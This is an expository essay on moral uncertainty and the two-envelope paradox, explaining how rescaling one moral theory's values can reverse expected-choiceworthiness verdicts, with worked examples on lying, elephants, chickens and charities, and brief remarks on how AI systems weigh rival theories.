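# The two-envelope paradox and how an AI system should weigh outcomes under rival moral theories

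## What does it mean to be uncertain between moral theories?

The two-envelope paradox is a puzzle about expected value, the average of a choice's possible results weighted by their probabilities. One of two sealed envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and a short calculation seems to show that swapping is better whichever envelope one holds. A similar problem arises in ethics when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. If she averages an act's value across the theories, the result can favour the act or its opposite depending on the units she uses for each theory's values.

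Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty. Catholic theologians debated a version of it from the sixteenth century on, asking what a believer should do if Church authorities disagreed. The modern literature is young. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treat the subject at length.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

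Suppose Alice can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do. She may still not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and another malaria trial would not help her with that. A government considering a carbon tax can be in the same position. Its members may know exactly how much the tax would cost people now alive and how much it would benefit people in the future, but not how to weigh one group against the other.

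Factual and moral doubt are often mixed. In another of the book's cases, Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. It would be odd if she had to settle this before deciding what to eat, and MacAskill and colleagues take that as a reason to handle both kinds of doubt by the same method.

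That method needs probabilities. A credence is the probability that a decision-maker gives to a theory or a factual claim, a number between 0 and 1, and her credences in the rival theories add up to 1. Here one may object that a fundamental moral truth could not have been otherwise, so that talk of its "chances" makes no sense. But the same holds in arithmetic. The thousandth digit of π either is a 7 or is not, and a person who has not worked it out can reasonably give the claim a credence of 0.1 and pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is true. (Standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so this answer leaves some formal repair work, which the book postpones.)

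Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, doubt that moral uncertainty needs its own rule. They think a person ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of what she believes. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. On a scale where 100 is full health, the whole vial would bring Anne to 50 or Charlotte to 100. Splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

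| Option | Only human welfare counts | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial isn't the best option on either view, so Susan can be certain that the true theory does not recommend it. It still looks like the sensible choice, since it falls at most two points short of the best option, while either of the others might fall about fifty short. If that is right, there is some sense of "ought" that depends on a person's moral credences. The case is persuasive, but its averages have a clear meaning because a point of Anne's welfare is worth the same in both columns. Many pairs of moral theories have no such common measure.

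### How numbers represent a theory

At minimum, a moral theory ranks options. MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), defines a theory as a function that takes any choice situation and orders the available options by choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, all things considered. A value function represents that ordering with numbers, giving more choiceworthy options higher numbers.

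If a moral theory is merely ordinal, the numbers it assigns to options show only their ranking, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Averaging requires more information than a ranking, because an average depends on the size of the gaps between the numbers.

The usual way to give the gaps a meaning is through risk, based on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If a theory ranks gambles as well as sure things, and the ranking meets a few consistency conditions, then the ranking of gambles fixes the relative size of the gaps. A second medical case, in which the only doubt is factual, shows how. A patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. Drug A cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, drug C does the reverse, and drug B almost completely cures either. MacAskill's thesis scores a full cure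 at 100, an almost complete cure at 99 and death at 0. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern reading, the 99 means that an almost complete cure for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a full cure and a 1 per cent chance of death.

Now multiply all three scores by 5 and add 7. They become 507, 502 and 7. The gamble is worth 0.99 × 507 + 0.01 × 7, which is 502, the new score of the almost complete cure. So the new numbers express the same claim about risk as the old ones, and the same would hold for every other gamble. In general, if V is a value function for a theory of this kind, then so is

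V′ = kV + c, for any positive number k and any number c.

This is rescaling, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Whoever assigns the numbers chooses both the zero and the size of the unit. Some theories may have a natural zero, which removes the choice of c, but k can still be chosen freely.

### The truth-or-lie example

With credences and value functions in hand, a decision-maker can compute an option's expected choiceworthiness: multiply the option's value under each theory by her credence in that theory, and add up the results. For theories T₁ to Tₙ, with credences p₁ to pₙ and value functions V₁ to Vₙ, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

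p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + … + pₙVₙ(A).

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) describes the rule of choosing the option with the highest total as the most prominent account of how to act under moral uncertainty. The paper argues against the rule because extreme theories can dominate it.

Baker illustrates the rule with a small social lie that would spare everyone a trivial awkwardness. The agent has a credence of 1/3 in Kantian deontology, on which lying breaches a strict duty, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Telling the truth scores 10 under the Kantian theory and 1 under the utilitarian one, while lying scores −100 and 2. The weighted average is (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4 for telling the truth and (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32 for lying. Under the rule, she should tell the truth, even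 though she thinks it twice as likely as not that lying is right, because the options differ by 110 points on the Kantian theory and by only 1 on the utilitarian one, which more than offsets her higher credence in utilitarianism.

But any positive multiple of the utilitarian numbers represents utilitarianism equally well. Multiply them by 1,000:

| Option | Kantian value | Utilitarian value | Average | Utilitarian value × 1,000 | New average |
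|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 670 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 | 2,000 | 1,300 |

The advice has reversed, even though the Kantian column and the credences are unchanged. A utilitarian would also still rank the two options, and any gamble between them, as before.

Adding a constant to the utilitarian numbers makes no difference, because it raises the average of both options by the same amount, but multiplying them by k can change which option wins. Lying has the higher average when (2/3) × k × 1 exceeds (1/3) × 110, that is, when k is greater than 55. With Baker's original numbers, the rule favours lying only if the agent's credence in utilitarianism is above 99.1 per cent, whereas with the multiplied numbers the threshold is 9.9 per cent. Choosing a unit thus has the same effect as a huge shift in credence, even though the agent has learned nothing new about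 ethics.

Uncertainty about facts alone does not cause this problem. The doctor with three drugs has one value function, which covers both of the conditions her patient might have. If she multiplies it by 5 and adds 7, the expected values of drugs A, B and C go from 50, 99 and 50 to 257, 502 and 257, and drug B is still the best choice. The ranking can change only when there are two value functions and someone can rescale one without rescaling the other.

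None of this refutes the averaging rule. Baker notes that his numbers are only illustrative, and he grants for the sake of argument a proposal by MacAskill and colleagues that many moral theories share one scale of choiceworthiness. If they do, a person who multiplies the utilitarian column by 1,000 is no longer just changing the notation, but claiming that a white lie matters much more, if utilitarianism is true, than Baker's table implies. The table therefore contains information that neither theory's ranking of options supplies. This information is an intertheoretic comparison, which is a claim that a difference in value under one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference under another. Baker's example works because readers readily agree that the lie matters more if Kant is right than if the utilitarians are, though it is harder to say what justifies their agreement.

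### Is there a correct multiplier?

One view is that units of value cannot be compared across moral theories. If a theory consists only of its ranking of options and gambles, and that ranking leaves the unit open, then it is meaningless to call a unit of Kantian value larger or smaller than a unit of utilitarian value. MacAskill and colleagues think this argument would also rule out comparisons that make sense. For example, people understand the remark that Laura once saw theft from a large company as a minor wrong and now finds it appalling, although it compares the size of a wrong across two moral outlooks. A sceptic can answer that Laura has only moved theft to a worse place in her ranking of misdeeds. The book's reply is that a shift in rank would not explain why it seems reasonable to pass up factory-farmed chicken because of a modest credence in animal rights, since that reasoning depends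 on how much is at stake. The reply has some force, but at most it shows that some comparisons make sense. It does not establish whether the multiplier in the truth-or-lie case is above or below 55, which the averaging rule requires.

The two-envelope paradox may help here, since there too the recommended choice depends on what one holds fixed while measuring everything else. *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, a web essay by Brian Tomasik on Reducing Suffering, draws this parallel. It considers two versions of utilitarianism that disagree about how much an elephant counts relative to a human. Multiplying one of the two value functions by 1,000 reverses the choice between creating one happy human and creating two happy elephants. Tomasik finds no obvious candidate for the right multiplier, and he concludes that the paradox can be solved when the uncertainty is factual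 but not when it is moral. We still need to settle whether a correct multiplier exists and whether the known solutions to the envelope paradox supply it.

A private person can often live with moral views that she has never put on one scale. A planner who has to divide a budget has less room to do so. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model compares malaria nets, campaigns for cage-free hens and grants for AI policy on a single scale, under several moral worldviews at once, and uses one human life-year as the base unit, with a value of 1.0. The choice of unit is only a matter of notation within a single worldview, but it can become a moral assumption when several are combined. If the planner adds up the scores from each worldview, she treats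 a human life-year as equally important in all of them. A planner who instead set a year of a hen's suffering at 1.0 could divide the money differently. The model offers up to nine ways of combining worldviews, and not all of them need be sensitive to the unit in this way.

Designers of AI systems face the same choice, sometimes explicitly. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) proposes a model that scores an action by a weighted sum of values and treats a total near zero as morally grey. Rescaling one of the components changes which actions count as grey. *MET* (2026) includes a prompt that offers a language model several ways to reason under moral uncertainty. One is to maximise expected value, but the prompt doesn't specify the scale. Another is to compare several frameworks without reducing them to a single metric.

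In other systems, nobody writes the weights down. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has Claude make most decisions by weighing benefits and drawbacks, with a short list of absolute prohibitions that rule out options and are never weighed themselves. Anthropic's summary of the document says the company wants Claude to handle real decisions skilfully under "moral uncertainty and disagreement", but the company gives no exchange rate between moral theories. Still, if a system's trade-offs between, say, honesty and welfare are reasonably consistent, an observer who knew its credence in each theory could work out the multiplier that would reproduce them.

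## Where does the two-envelope argument about money go wrong?

The truth-or-lie case has no agreed answer to check the averaging rule against. The two-envelope puzzle is easier to study because its answer is obvious. A player picks one of two shuffled envelopes, one with twice as much money as the other, and may swap before opening it. Nothing she knows distinguishes the envelopes, so she has no reason to swap.

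The argument for swapping goes as follows. Call the amount in her envelope x. The other envelope contains either 2x or x/2, and the two are equally likely, so its expected value is

½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 1.25x.

That is a quarter more than she has, so she should swap. After swapping, she can call the new amount y and repeat the argument, which now favours swapping back, and so on forever.

*The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, by the economist Nalebuff, traces the idea to a 1942 puzzle by Maurice Kraitchik. Two men each claim to have the finer necktie, and a referee makes the winner give his tie to the loser. Each man reasons that he may lose his tie but may also win a better one, so the game must favour him. Martin Gardner, who later popularised the puzzle, admitted that he could not find a simple way to explain the players' mistake. Proving that swapping is pointless is easy. *Anna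 Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, by the statistician Gill (2020), points out that the task is to find the faulty step in the argument for swapping, and that the argument is loose enough for people to have found one in several places.

### A unit that changes size

Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. If the player holds the $10, swapping gains her $10, and if she holds the $20, it loses her $10. Her expected gain is zero. The argument for swapping gets a different result because it measures both envelopes in units of x:

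| | She holds $10 | She holds $20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her envelope, in dollars | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Other envelope, in dollars | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Her envelope, in units of x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other envelope, in units of x | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The value of x is $10 in the first column and $20 in the second. If she swaps, she gains x in the first column and loses half of x in the second, and both amounts are $10.

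The figure of 1.25 is still a correct average of the ratio between the amount in the other envelope and the amount in one's own. Lawrence Waldman, a reader who wrote to Nalebuff, pointed out that going from $10 to $20 is a gain of 100 per cent, while going from $20 to $10 is a loss of only 50 per cent. So two people who trade envelopes can each expect a gain of 25 per cent, even though trading creates no money. The mistake is to use this average percentage to decide whether to trade.

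Ackermans (2025) makes this precise in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*. Let A be the amount in the player's envelope and B the amount in the other. The average of B/A is 1.25, and by symmetry so is the average of A/B. Both statements are true, but the rule that she should take B whenever the average of B/A is greater than 1 is wrong. The relevant figure is the average of B divided by the average of A, which in the example is 15/15, or 1.

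Measuring money in units of unknown size is sometimes safe. Suppose the unit is the total in both envelopes. The player then holds either a third or two thirds of a unit, each with probability ½, and so does the other envelope. Both average half a unit, which is the right answer, even though she doesn't know how many dollars the unit contains. Ackermans, building on an earlier proposal by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, gives a condition for when a unit is safe to use. The possibilities are divided into cases so that, within each case, both envelopes are fixed multiples of the unit. Comparing averages is then safe if the unit has the same expected size, *z* dollars, in every case. If her envelope contains *a* units in some case, its expected value in that case is *a* × *z* dollars, so averaging over the cases gives *z* times her average in units. The same holds for the other envelope, so the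 two rank the same in dollars as in units. The total meets this condition because it is $30 in both columns, but *x* does not.

A variant that Nalebuff also discusses shows that the 1.25 figure is sometimes a good reason to swap. Someone puts money in an envelope for Ali, then tosses a coin and fills a second envelope for Baba with double that sum if it lands heads or half if it lands tails. If Ali's envelope contains $10, Baba's contains $20 or $5, which averages $12.50, so Ali should want to swap. Her amount was settled before the toss, so it has the same expected size whichever way the coin lands. The same formula is wrong for Baba only because of how the envelopes were filled. His amount depends on the coin, so he can't use it as a unit in the same way.

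A defender of the original argument might answer that x does not shift, because it is the fixed but unknown sum in the player's envelope. The other envelope then contains either 2x or x/2. Ackermans accepts that each possibility has a probability of ½ and that the average is 1.25x, but he denies that this average is any guide to what she should do. He calls the list of possibilities an impoverished sample space because it leaves out her uncertainty about x itself.

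Leaving out some uncertainty is often harmless. Someone who only wants to estimate how likely it is that the President of the European Commission is a woman may not need to list everyone who might hold the post. In the envelope case, though, the omitted uncertainty affects the decision. Swapping gains the player $1 if x is $1 and that is the smallest possible sum, but loses her $100 if x is $200 and that is the largest. If she fixes the contents of the other envelope instead, she gets a different list of possibilities and the opposite advice. She can safely fix the total, for the same reason that the total works as a unit.

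Spanos (2026) also defends this repair in *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum*, arguing that the analysis should begin before anyone has picked an envelope, when one contains an unknown amount θ and the other 2θ. Each envelope is then worth 1.5θ on average, so the player should be indifferent between them.

### What the player believes about the amounts

Nalebuff thinks this kind of answer is incomplete. It explains why nobody should pay to swap sealed envelopes. But suppose the player opens hers and finds $20. Then x is fixed at $20, and she still seems able to reason that the other envelope is equally likely to contain $10 or $40, which averages $25.

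Whether $10 and $40 are equally likely depends on her prior, meaning what she believed before she looked. The envelopes contain either ($10, $20) or ($20, $40), and the shuffle was just as likely to give her the $20 from one pair as from the other. So the odds between $10 and $40 are the odds she gave those pairs in advance, which are even only if she thought the pairs equally likely. For the argument to work whatever she finds, she must also think the same of ($40, $80), ($80, $160) and every larger pair, and of ($5, $10) and every smaller one. But the probabilities in a proper prior add up to 1, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to infinity if each is above zero, or to zero if each is zero. So no proper prior makes double and half equally likely at every amount.

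Suppose, for example, that she knows the pair is ($10, $20), ($20, $40) or ($40, $80), and she gives each a probability of 1/3.

| Amount she finds | Chance of finding it | Expected gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1/6 | +$10 |
| $20 | 1/3 | +$5 |
| $40 | 1/3 | +$10 |
| $80 | 1/6 | −$40 |

If she looks first, she should swap unless she finds $80, which means swapping five times out of six. If she decides without looking, her expected gain from swapping is zero under the chances in the middle column, because the rare loss at $80 cancels all the gains.

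Even the gains in the table can vanish if a second player holds the other envelope and has to agree to the trade. Someone who finds $80 will refuse. Someone who finds $40 should then refuse too, because the only person who might still accept has $20. The holder of $20 should refuse for the same reason, which leaves the holder of $10 with nobody to trade with. Nalebuff credits an argument of this form to one of his readers.

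The diagnoses based on the shifting unit and on the prior describe the same fact. The first is that the amount she holds tends to be larger when she has the larger envelope, and the second is that her chance of having the larger envelope depends on the amount she holds. These are equivalent because dependence in probability theory runs both ways. Gill proves that this dependence exists for every proper prior. Let A be the amount in her envelope and B the amount in the other. When A is larger than B, the average of A is above the average of B. By symmetry, the average of B when B is smaller equals the average of A when A is smaller. So A is larger on average when it is the larger of the two, and therefore cannot be independent of whether it is the larger. If the averages are infinite, Gill first squeezes all the amounts into a finite range without changing their order, and then the same proof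 works.

If she has no idea how much money is involved, she should know as little about the sum in cents as in dollars, so her beliefs should look the same after she multiplies every amount by 100. As Gill explains, the only distribution that stays the same under every such change of scale has a density proportional to 1/x. It gives equal weight to the ranges from $1 to $2, $2 to $4, $4 to $8, and so on without end, so its probabilities can't add up to 1 and it isn't a proper distribution. She can make it proper by cutting it off at some very small and some very large sum. Double and half are then equally likely at every amount except those near the two ends. The premise of the switching argument can therefore be correct for almost every amount, as long as it fails badly enough for the largest ones.

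We can also represent her ignorance without a single prior. *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved with Imprecise Probabilities* (2025) describes her beliefs by a set of probability distributions, all consistent with what she has been told, and defends initial indifference between the envelopes on that basis. This approach suits the puzzle, which gives no information about how the sums were chosen.

### When every amount favours a swap

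Broome (1995) showed in *The two-envelope paradox* that some proper priors bring the paradox back. In a much-discussed example, the envelopes contain 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pair ($1, $2) has a probability of 1/3, ($2, $4) has 2/9, and ($4, $8) has 4/27. The probabilities add up to 1.

If the player finds $1, the other envelope must contain $2. Suppose she finds some larger amount a. The pair (a, 2a) is two thirds as probable as the pair (a/2, a), so the odds are three to two that the other envelope has the smaller sum. Its expected value is

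3/5 × a/2 + 2/5 × 2a = 0.3a + 0.8a = 1.1a.

She will therefore want to swap no matter how much she finds. Here a is a definite number of dollars, and the probabilities come from a proper prior. It seems she could swap without looking, but whoever holds the other envelope could make the same calculation.

The example is odd because the envelopes' average contents are infinite. The expected value of the smaller sum is 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …, where each term is 4/3 times the one before. Every example of this kind has infinite averages. If B had the higher expected value whatever amount A held, averaging over those amounts would make B worth more than A overall, but by symmetry they are worth the same. With finite averages, that is a contradiction. Ackermans finds that the problem arises exactly when each sum is more than half as likely to be the smaller one as the sum half its size. In the example,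 it is two thirds as likely.

Nalebuff, who constructed a proper prior of this type before Broome did, rejected the set-up because of its infinite average. If the game were worth an infinite amount, players should be willing to pay any price for even a tiny chance to play it. Many economists also reject the set-up, but they do so by assuming that utility, the value of money to the person who receives it, has an upper limit, which makes the expected utility of an envelope finite. Others point out that the amount of money in the world is finite. Chalmers (1994), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, finds this last reply insufficient because a contradiction in the mathematics would be just as troubling if nobody could ever fund the game.

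He argued that there is no contradiction. Each envelope can be worth 1.1 times the other if both have infinite value, because 1.1 times infinity is still infinity. He also proved that swapping without looking brings no expected gain whenever the expected contents are finite. But he later decided that he had solved only the numerical half of the puzzle. The player still has to decide whether to swap, and she knows that she will want to as soon as she looks.

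One way to see what is wrong is to write out her expected gain term by term. She has the smaller or the larger sum of each pair with equal probability, so the pair ($1, $2) contributes a gain of 1/6 and a loss of 1/6. The next pair contributes 2/9 each way, the one after that 8/27, and so on. The total depends on how she groups the terms:

| Grouping | Series | Total |
|---|---|---|
| By pair of envelopes | (1/6 − 1/6) + (2/9 − 2/9) + … | 0 |
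| By amount in her envelope | 1/6 + (−1/6 + 2/9) + (−2/9 + 8/27) + … | +∞ |
| By amount in the other envelope | −1/6 + (1/6 − 2/9) + (2/9 − 8/27) + … | −∞ |

Norton, in *Paradoxes For Probability*, shows the same behaviour with a simpler series and concludes that the expected gain is undefined. We still know that both players are in the same position, so they must gain equally, and that one player's gain is the other's loss. Only a gain of zero satisfies both conditions.

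Michael Clark and Nicholas Shackel (2000) thought that blaming infinity was too quick, since a gamble that always pays a dollar more than another is clearly better even if both have infinite expectations. They argued that the calculation in favour of swapping always includes a gain without the matching loss. Wherever she stops adding in the middle row of the table, every term has cancelled except the last gain. Ackermans agrees that the calculation misleads but objects to their describing it as another way to work out the average gain, because no average gain exists. He thinks the positive total measures how much she expects to want to swap after looking, which doesn't mean she should swap before looking.

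Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, supports this with a cleaner case, based on the eighteenth-century St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the game pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Two envelopes each hold the winnings from a separate game. If the player opens one and finds $16, she will want the other, which still has an infinite expected value. The same is true of any sum she might find, because every possible prize is finite. Yet before she looks, she has no reason to prefer either envelope.

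Chalmers rejects the step that relies on a form of dominance reasoning, the principle that an option is better overall if it has the higher expected value whatever some unknown quantity turns out to be. This plausible-sounding principle gives contradictory advice about the same choice. It favours swapping if the unknown quantity is the amount in the chooser's own envelope, but staying put if it is the amount in the other envelope. Chalmers suggests limiting the principle to cases where the expected values are finite, and leaves open whether a weaker limit would do.

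Gill doubts that a finite average is enough to make expected value a safe guide. Suppose the list of pairs stops at n = 20, so that the largest possible sum is $2,097,152, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up slightly to add up to 1. About one player in 20,000 holds the largest sum, and every other player who looks has an expected gain of at least 10 per cent from swapping. The expected gain before looking is zero again, but only because the rare player with the largest sum loses more than a million dollars by swapping. Gill argues that expected value is a poor guide here because we care about it as an approximation to long-run averages, and even a very long run may not come close to it. This may be a good reason to distrust expected value when rare outcomes dominate it, but it isn't needed to solve the puzzle, since the expected gain from swapping sealed envelopes is already zero.

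The ordinary solutions rely on a common unit, the dollar, and a proper prior over absolute amounts. The common unit lets the player notice that x is $10 in one case and $20 in the other. The prior gives the probability of each sum and, if the average is finite, guarantees that the gains and losses from a blind swap cancel. The dollar works as a common unit only if it is worth the same to her in every case, an assumption Ackermans makes explicit. He warns that in real decisions people are often unsure how much their unit is worth. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true may have the same problem and also lack a common unit like the dollar.

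## Does the paradox return when the units are moral?

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering builds a moral version of the paradox from two elephants and a human who are about to suffer a temporary pain. Someone can press one of two buttons, sparing either the human or both elephants. She has a credence of ½ in the view that every animal counts equally, and ½ in the view that animals count in proportion to the number of neurons in their brains. Tomasik takes an elephant to have a quarter as many neurons as a human. (He knows that this figure is wrong and keeps it so that the example works. A better estimate gives elephants about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.)

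If all animals count equally, sparing the elephants does twice as much good as sparing the human. If neurons count, it does half as much. The average is ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25, so she should spare the elephants. But if she takes sparing the elephants as the unit instead, sparing the human does either half or twice as much good, which again averages 1.25, so she should spare the human.

| Held fixed | Option | If animals count equally | If neurons count | Average |
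|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | Spare the human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human = 1 | Spare two elephants | 2 | ½ | 1.25 |
| Two elephants = 1 | Spare the human | ½ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Two elephants = 1 | Spare two elephants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The problem began with a wager about insects. If insects matter as much as humans, the world contains far more value than if they don't, so it seems prudent to act as though they do. In 2009 a writer called DanielLC pointed out to Tomasik that the same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. If humans matter vastly more than insects, the world again contains more value, so it seems prudent to act as though humans matter vastly more. Carl Shulman suggested the comparison with the two-envelope paradox in 2013.

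In practice, the wager for humans is the weaker of the two. Insects have more neurons in total than humans do, so they would outweigh humans even if every neuron counted equally. The wager for humans works only if one takes seriously the idea that moral weight grows faster than the number of neurons, for example as the square of that number.

### Unknown facts and unknown values

Tomasik thinks ordinary expected value solves the problem if the only uncertainty is about facts. Suppose a planner measures pleasure by how many neurons fire per second in certain regions of the brain. She can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. Scientists have studied humans, who score 1, but they have studied elephants less closely, and the pair is equally likely to score ½ or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so she gains 0.25 by choosing them and loses 0.25 by changing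 back. The human's score is the same in both cases, like the sum in Ali's envelope, which was fixed before the coin toss. If scientists had measured the elephants and were unsure about the human, she should choose the human.

Now suppose she knows every firing rate but is unsure whether to count animals equally or by neurons. She has two value functions, as in the truth-or-lie case. If both assign the human a value of 1, the elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. But if she multiplies the neuron-counting function by 1,000, the human has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251.

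We can see exactly what is missing by leaving the multiplier open. Let the human be worth 1 and the elephants 2 if animals count equally, and let the human be worth *h* and the elephants *h*/2 if neurons count. The averages are then

human: ½ + *h*/2  elephants: 1 + *h*/4

and the elephants win if *h* is less than 2. The top half of the table assumes that *h* is 1, and the bottom half assumes that it is 4. At 2 the options tie, and the total value at stake is the same on both views. In the money puzzle, the total was a safe unit because it was the same number of dollars whichever envelope the player held. Nothing comparable fixes *h*. Even a complete neuroscience would tell the planner only how many neurons each animal has.

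The same problem arises in cases that don't involve animals. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. Suppose it splits into 1,000 equal branches overnight, and someone can do 2 units of good today or 1 unit tomorrow in every branch. She thinks it equally likely that a branch matters as much as the original universe and that it matters a thousandth as much, and knowing all the physics wouldn't settle which is right. If she holds the importance of the original fixed, waiting is better, averaging 500.5 against 2 for acting today. If she holds the importance of a branch fixed, acting today is better, averaging 1,001 against 1,000 for waiting. Tomasik finds similar reversals when comparing a lie with a stubbed toe, and happiness with suffering.

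The paradox returns when someone is unsure of the exchange rate between two things she values. Suppose she values an animal partly for its brain size *s* and partly for being an individual, so that the animal is worth *f*(*s*) + *w*. If she has settled on *w*, valuing both causes no paradox, because she has a single value function and can average over any facts she is unsure of. But if she is unsure whether *w* should be 1 or some enormous number, holding *f* fixed makes the number of individuals dominate the average, while dividing everything by *w* makes brain size dominate it.

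### Two ways to compare humans and chickens

The choice of reference point can redirect a great deal of money. In a 2018 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky discussed how to divide funds between helping people and helping farm animals. The organisation estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky compared an "animal-inclusive" view, on which a chicken has at least 1 per cent of the moral weight of a human, with a "human-centric" view, on which it has effectively none.

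His method A holds the value of improving a human life fixed. If each view has a credence of ½ and the animal-inclusive figure is exactly 1 per cent, a chicken has an expected weight of 0.5 per cent of a human. Helping 1,000 humans is then worth as much as helping 200,000 chickens, so it would be worth less than a grant that helps 300,000 chickens and more than one that helps 100,000. Method B holds the value of improving a chicken's life fixed. A human is then worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so the human-centric view dominates the average. Under method A, a credence of just over 10 per cent in the animal-inclusive view is enough to direct a lot of money to chickens, while under method B, the same credence in the human-centric view has almost the same effect as being certain of it.

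Suppose that, on the human-centric view, a chicken has a millionth of a human's weight rather than none.

| | Animal-inclusive | Human-centric | Average | Implied value of a chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: chickens in units of a human | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0050005 | about 1/200 of a human |
| Method B: humans in units of a chicken | 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,050 | about 1/500,000 of a human |

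The credences and the two views are the same in both rows, yet a chicken is worth 2,500 times as much in the first.

The reason is a fact about averages. Let X be the value of improving a chicken's life and Y the value of improving a human's. Method A averages X/Y. Method B averages Y/X, and its reciprocal gives the implied value of a chicken. Suppose that X/Y equals *r* with probability *p* and *s* with probability 1 − *p*, where both are positive. Multiplying out the two averages gives

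E(X/Y) × E(Y/X) = 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *s*)²/(*rs*).

The last term is positive unless *r* and *s* are equal or one of them is certain. So E(X/Y) is larger than 1/E(Y/X) whenever the ratio is uncertain, and equal to it otherwise. (With more than two possible ratios, every pair adds a term of the same form.) For the elephants, *r* is 2 and *s* is ½, and the product is 1.5625, which is 1.25 squared. When the ratio is uncertain, each species gets less relative weight if it serves as the unit than if the other does. If a chicken's weight might be exactly zero, method B has no finite average, because it divides by zero.

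A planner who maximises expected value needs the ratio E(X)/E(Y), as with money. This equals the method A figure if Y is the same on both views, and the method B figure if X is the same on both. Using either method therefore means making a substantive assumption about which value is fixed.

An example in *multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how an average ratio can mislead. If hedonism is true, meaning that only pleasure and pain matter, spending on animal welfare produces 500 units of value and spending on global health produces 1. If hedonism is false, the figures are 1 and 1,000. With each possibility at 50 per cent, averaging the ratios makes animal welfare look about 250 times as good. But its expected value is 250.5, against 500.5 for global health. The post stipulates that a unit means the same in both cases, an assumption for which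 Karnofsky could not find a principle.

Karnofsky found method A more intuitive because it implies that more is at stake in the world if animals count, which seemed right to him. That is reasonable, but a human-centric planner could reply that it assumes she gives human lives the same importance as her opponent does, when she may think they matter more. Karnofsky concluded that the two views might be "philosophically incommensurable", with no conversion factor between them.

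He also saw a difficulty that an agreed conversion factor would not remove. Some people hold the human-centric view because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight, which rest largely on ignorance, and so fall back on convention. Giving their view a probability and including it in an average of explicit estimates assumes that they are wrong to reject that method.

### Why the dollar solutions do not carry over

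Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, distinguishes three difficulties that people tend to conflate when they make the comparison with envelopes. One of them, which he calls the pinning problem, arises when someone uses an uncertain amount as a unit although its size differs from case to case, as *x* does in the money puzzle. Counting in dollars solves the problem there.

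The ratio incorporation problem is how to revise one's estimates after learning a ratio between them. Suppose an oracle reveals that a $1,000 donation to a tuberculosis charity is equally likely to do ten times or half as much good as the same donation to a charity that removes lead. If a donor holds the value of the lead charity at 1, the tuberculosis charity is worth 10 or ½, an average of 5.25, and she should prefer it. If she is instead confident that the tuberculosis charity does 10 units of good, and adjusts her estimate of the lead charity to fit the true ratio, the lead charity is worth 1 or 20, an average of 10.5, and she should prefer the lead charity. She cannot work out from the ratios alone which estimate to adjust.

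In the money puzzle, the player uses a prior over absolute amounts to do this. A donor with a prior over how much good each charity does could use the oracle's information in the same way.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Shiller's essay, suggested avoiding the choice of unit by taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which raises each ratio to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Inverting every ratio inverts their geometric mean, so the unit makes no difference. In Grilo's example, a human has 389 times the welfare capacity of a chicken with probability 1/12 and about three times with probability 11/12. Ordinary averaging gives a chicken 0.305 of a human's capacity if the human is the unit and 0.028 if the chicken is. The geometric mean gives about 0.22 either way.

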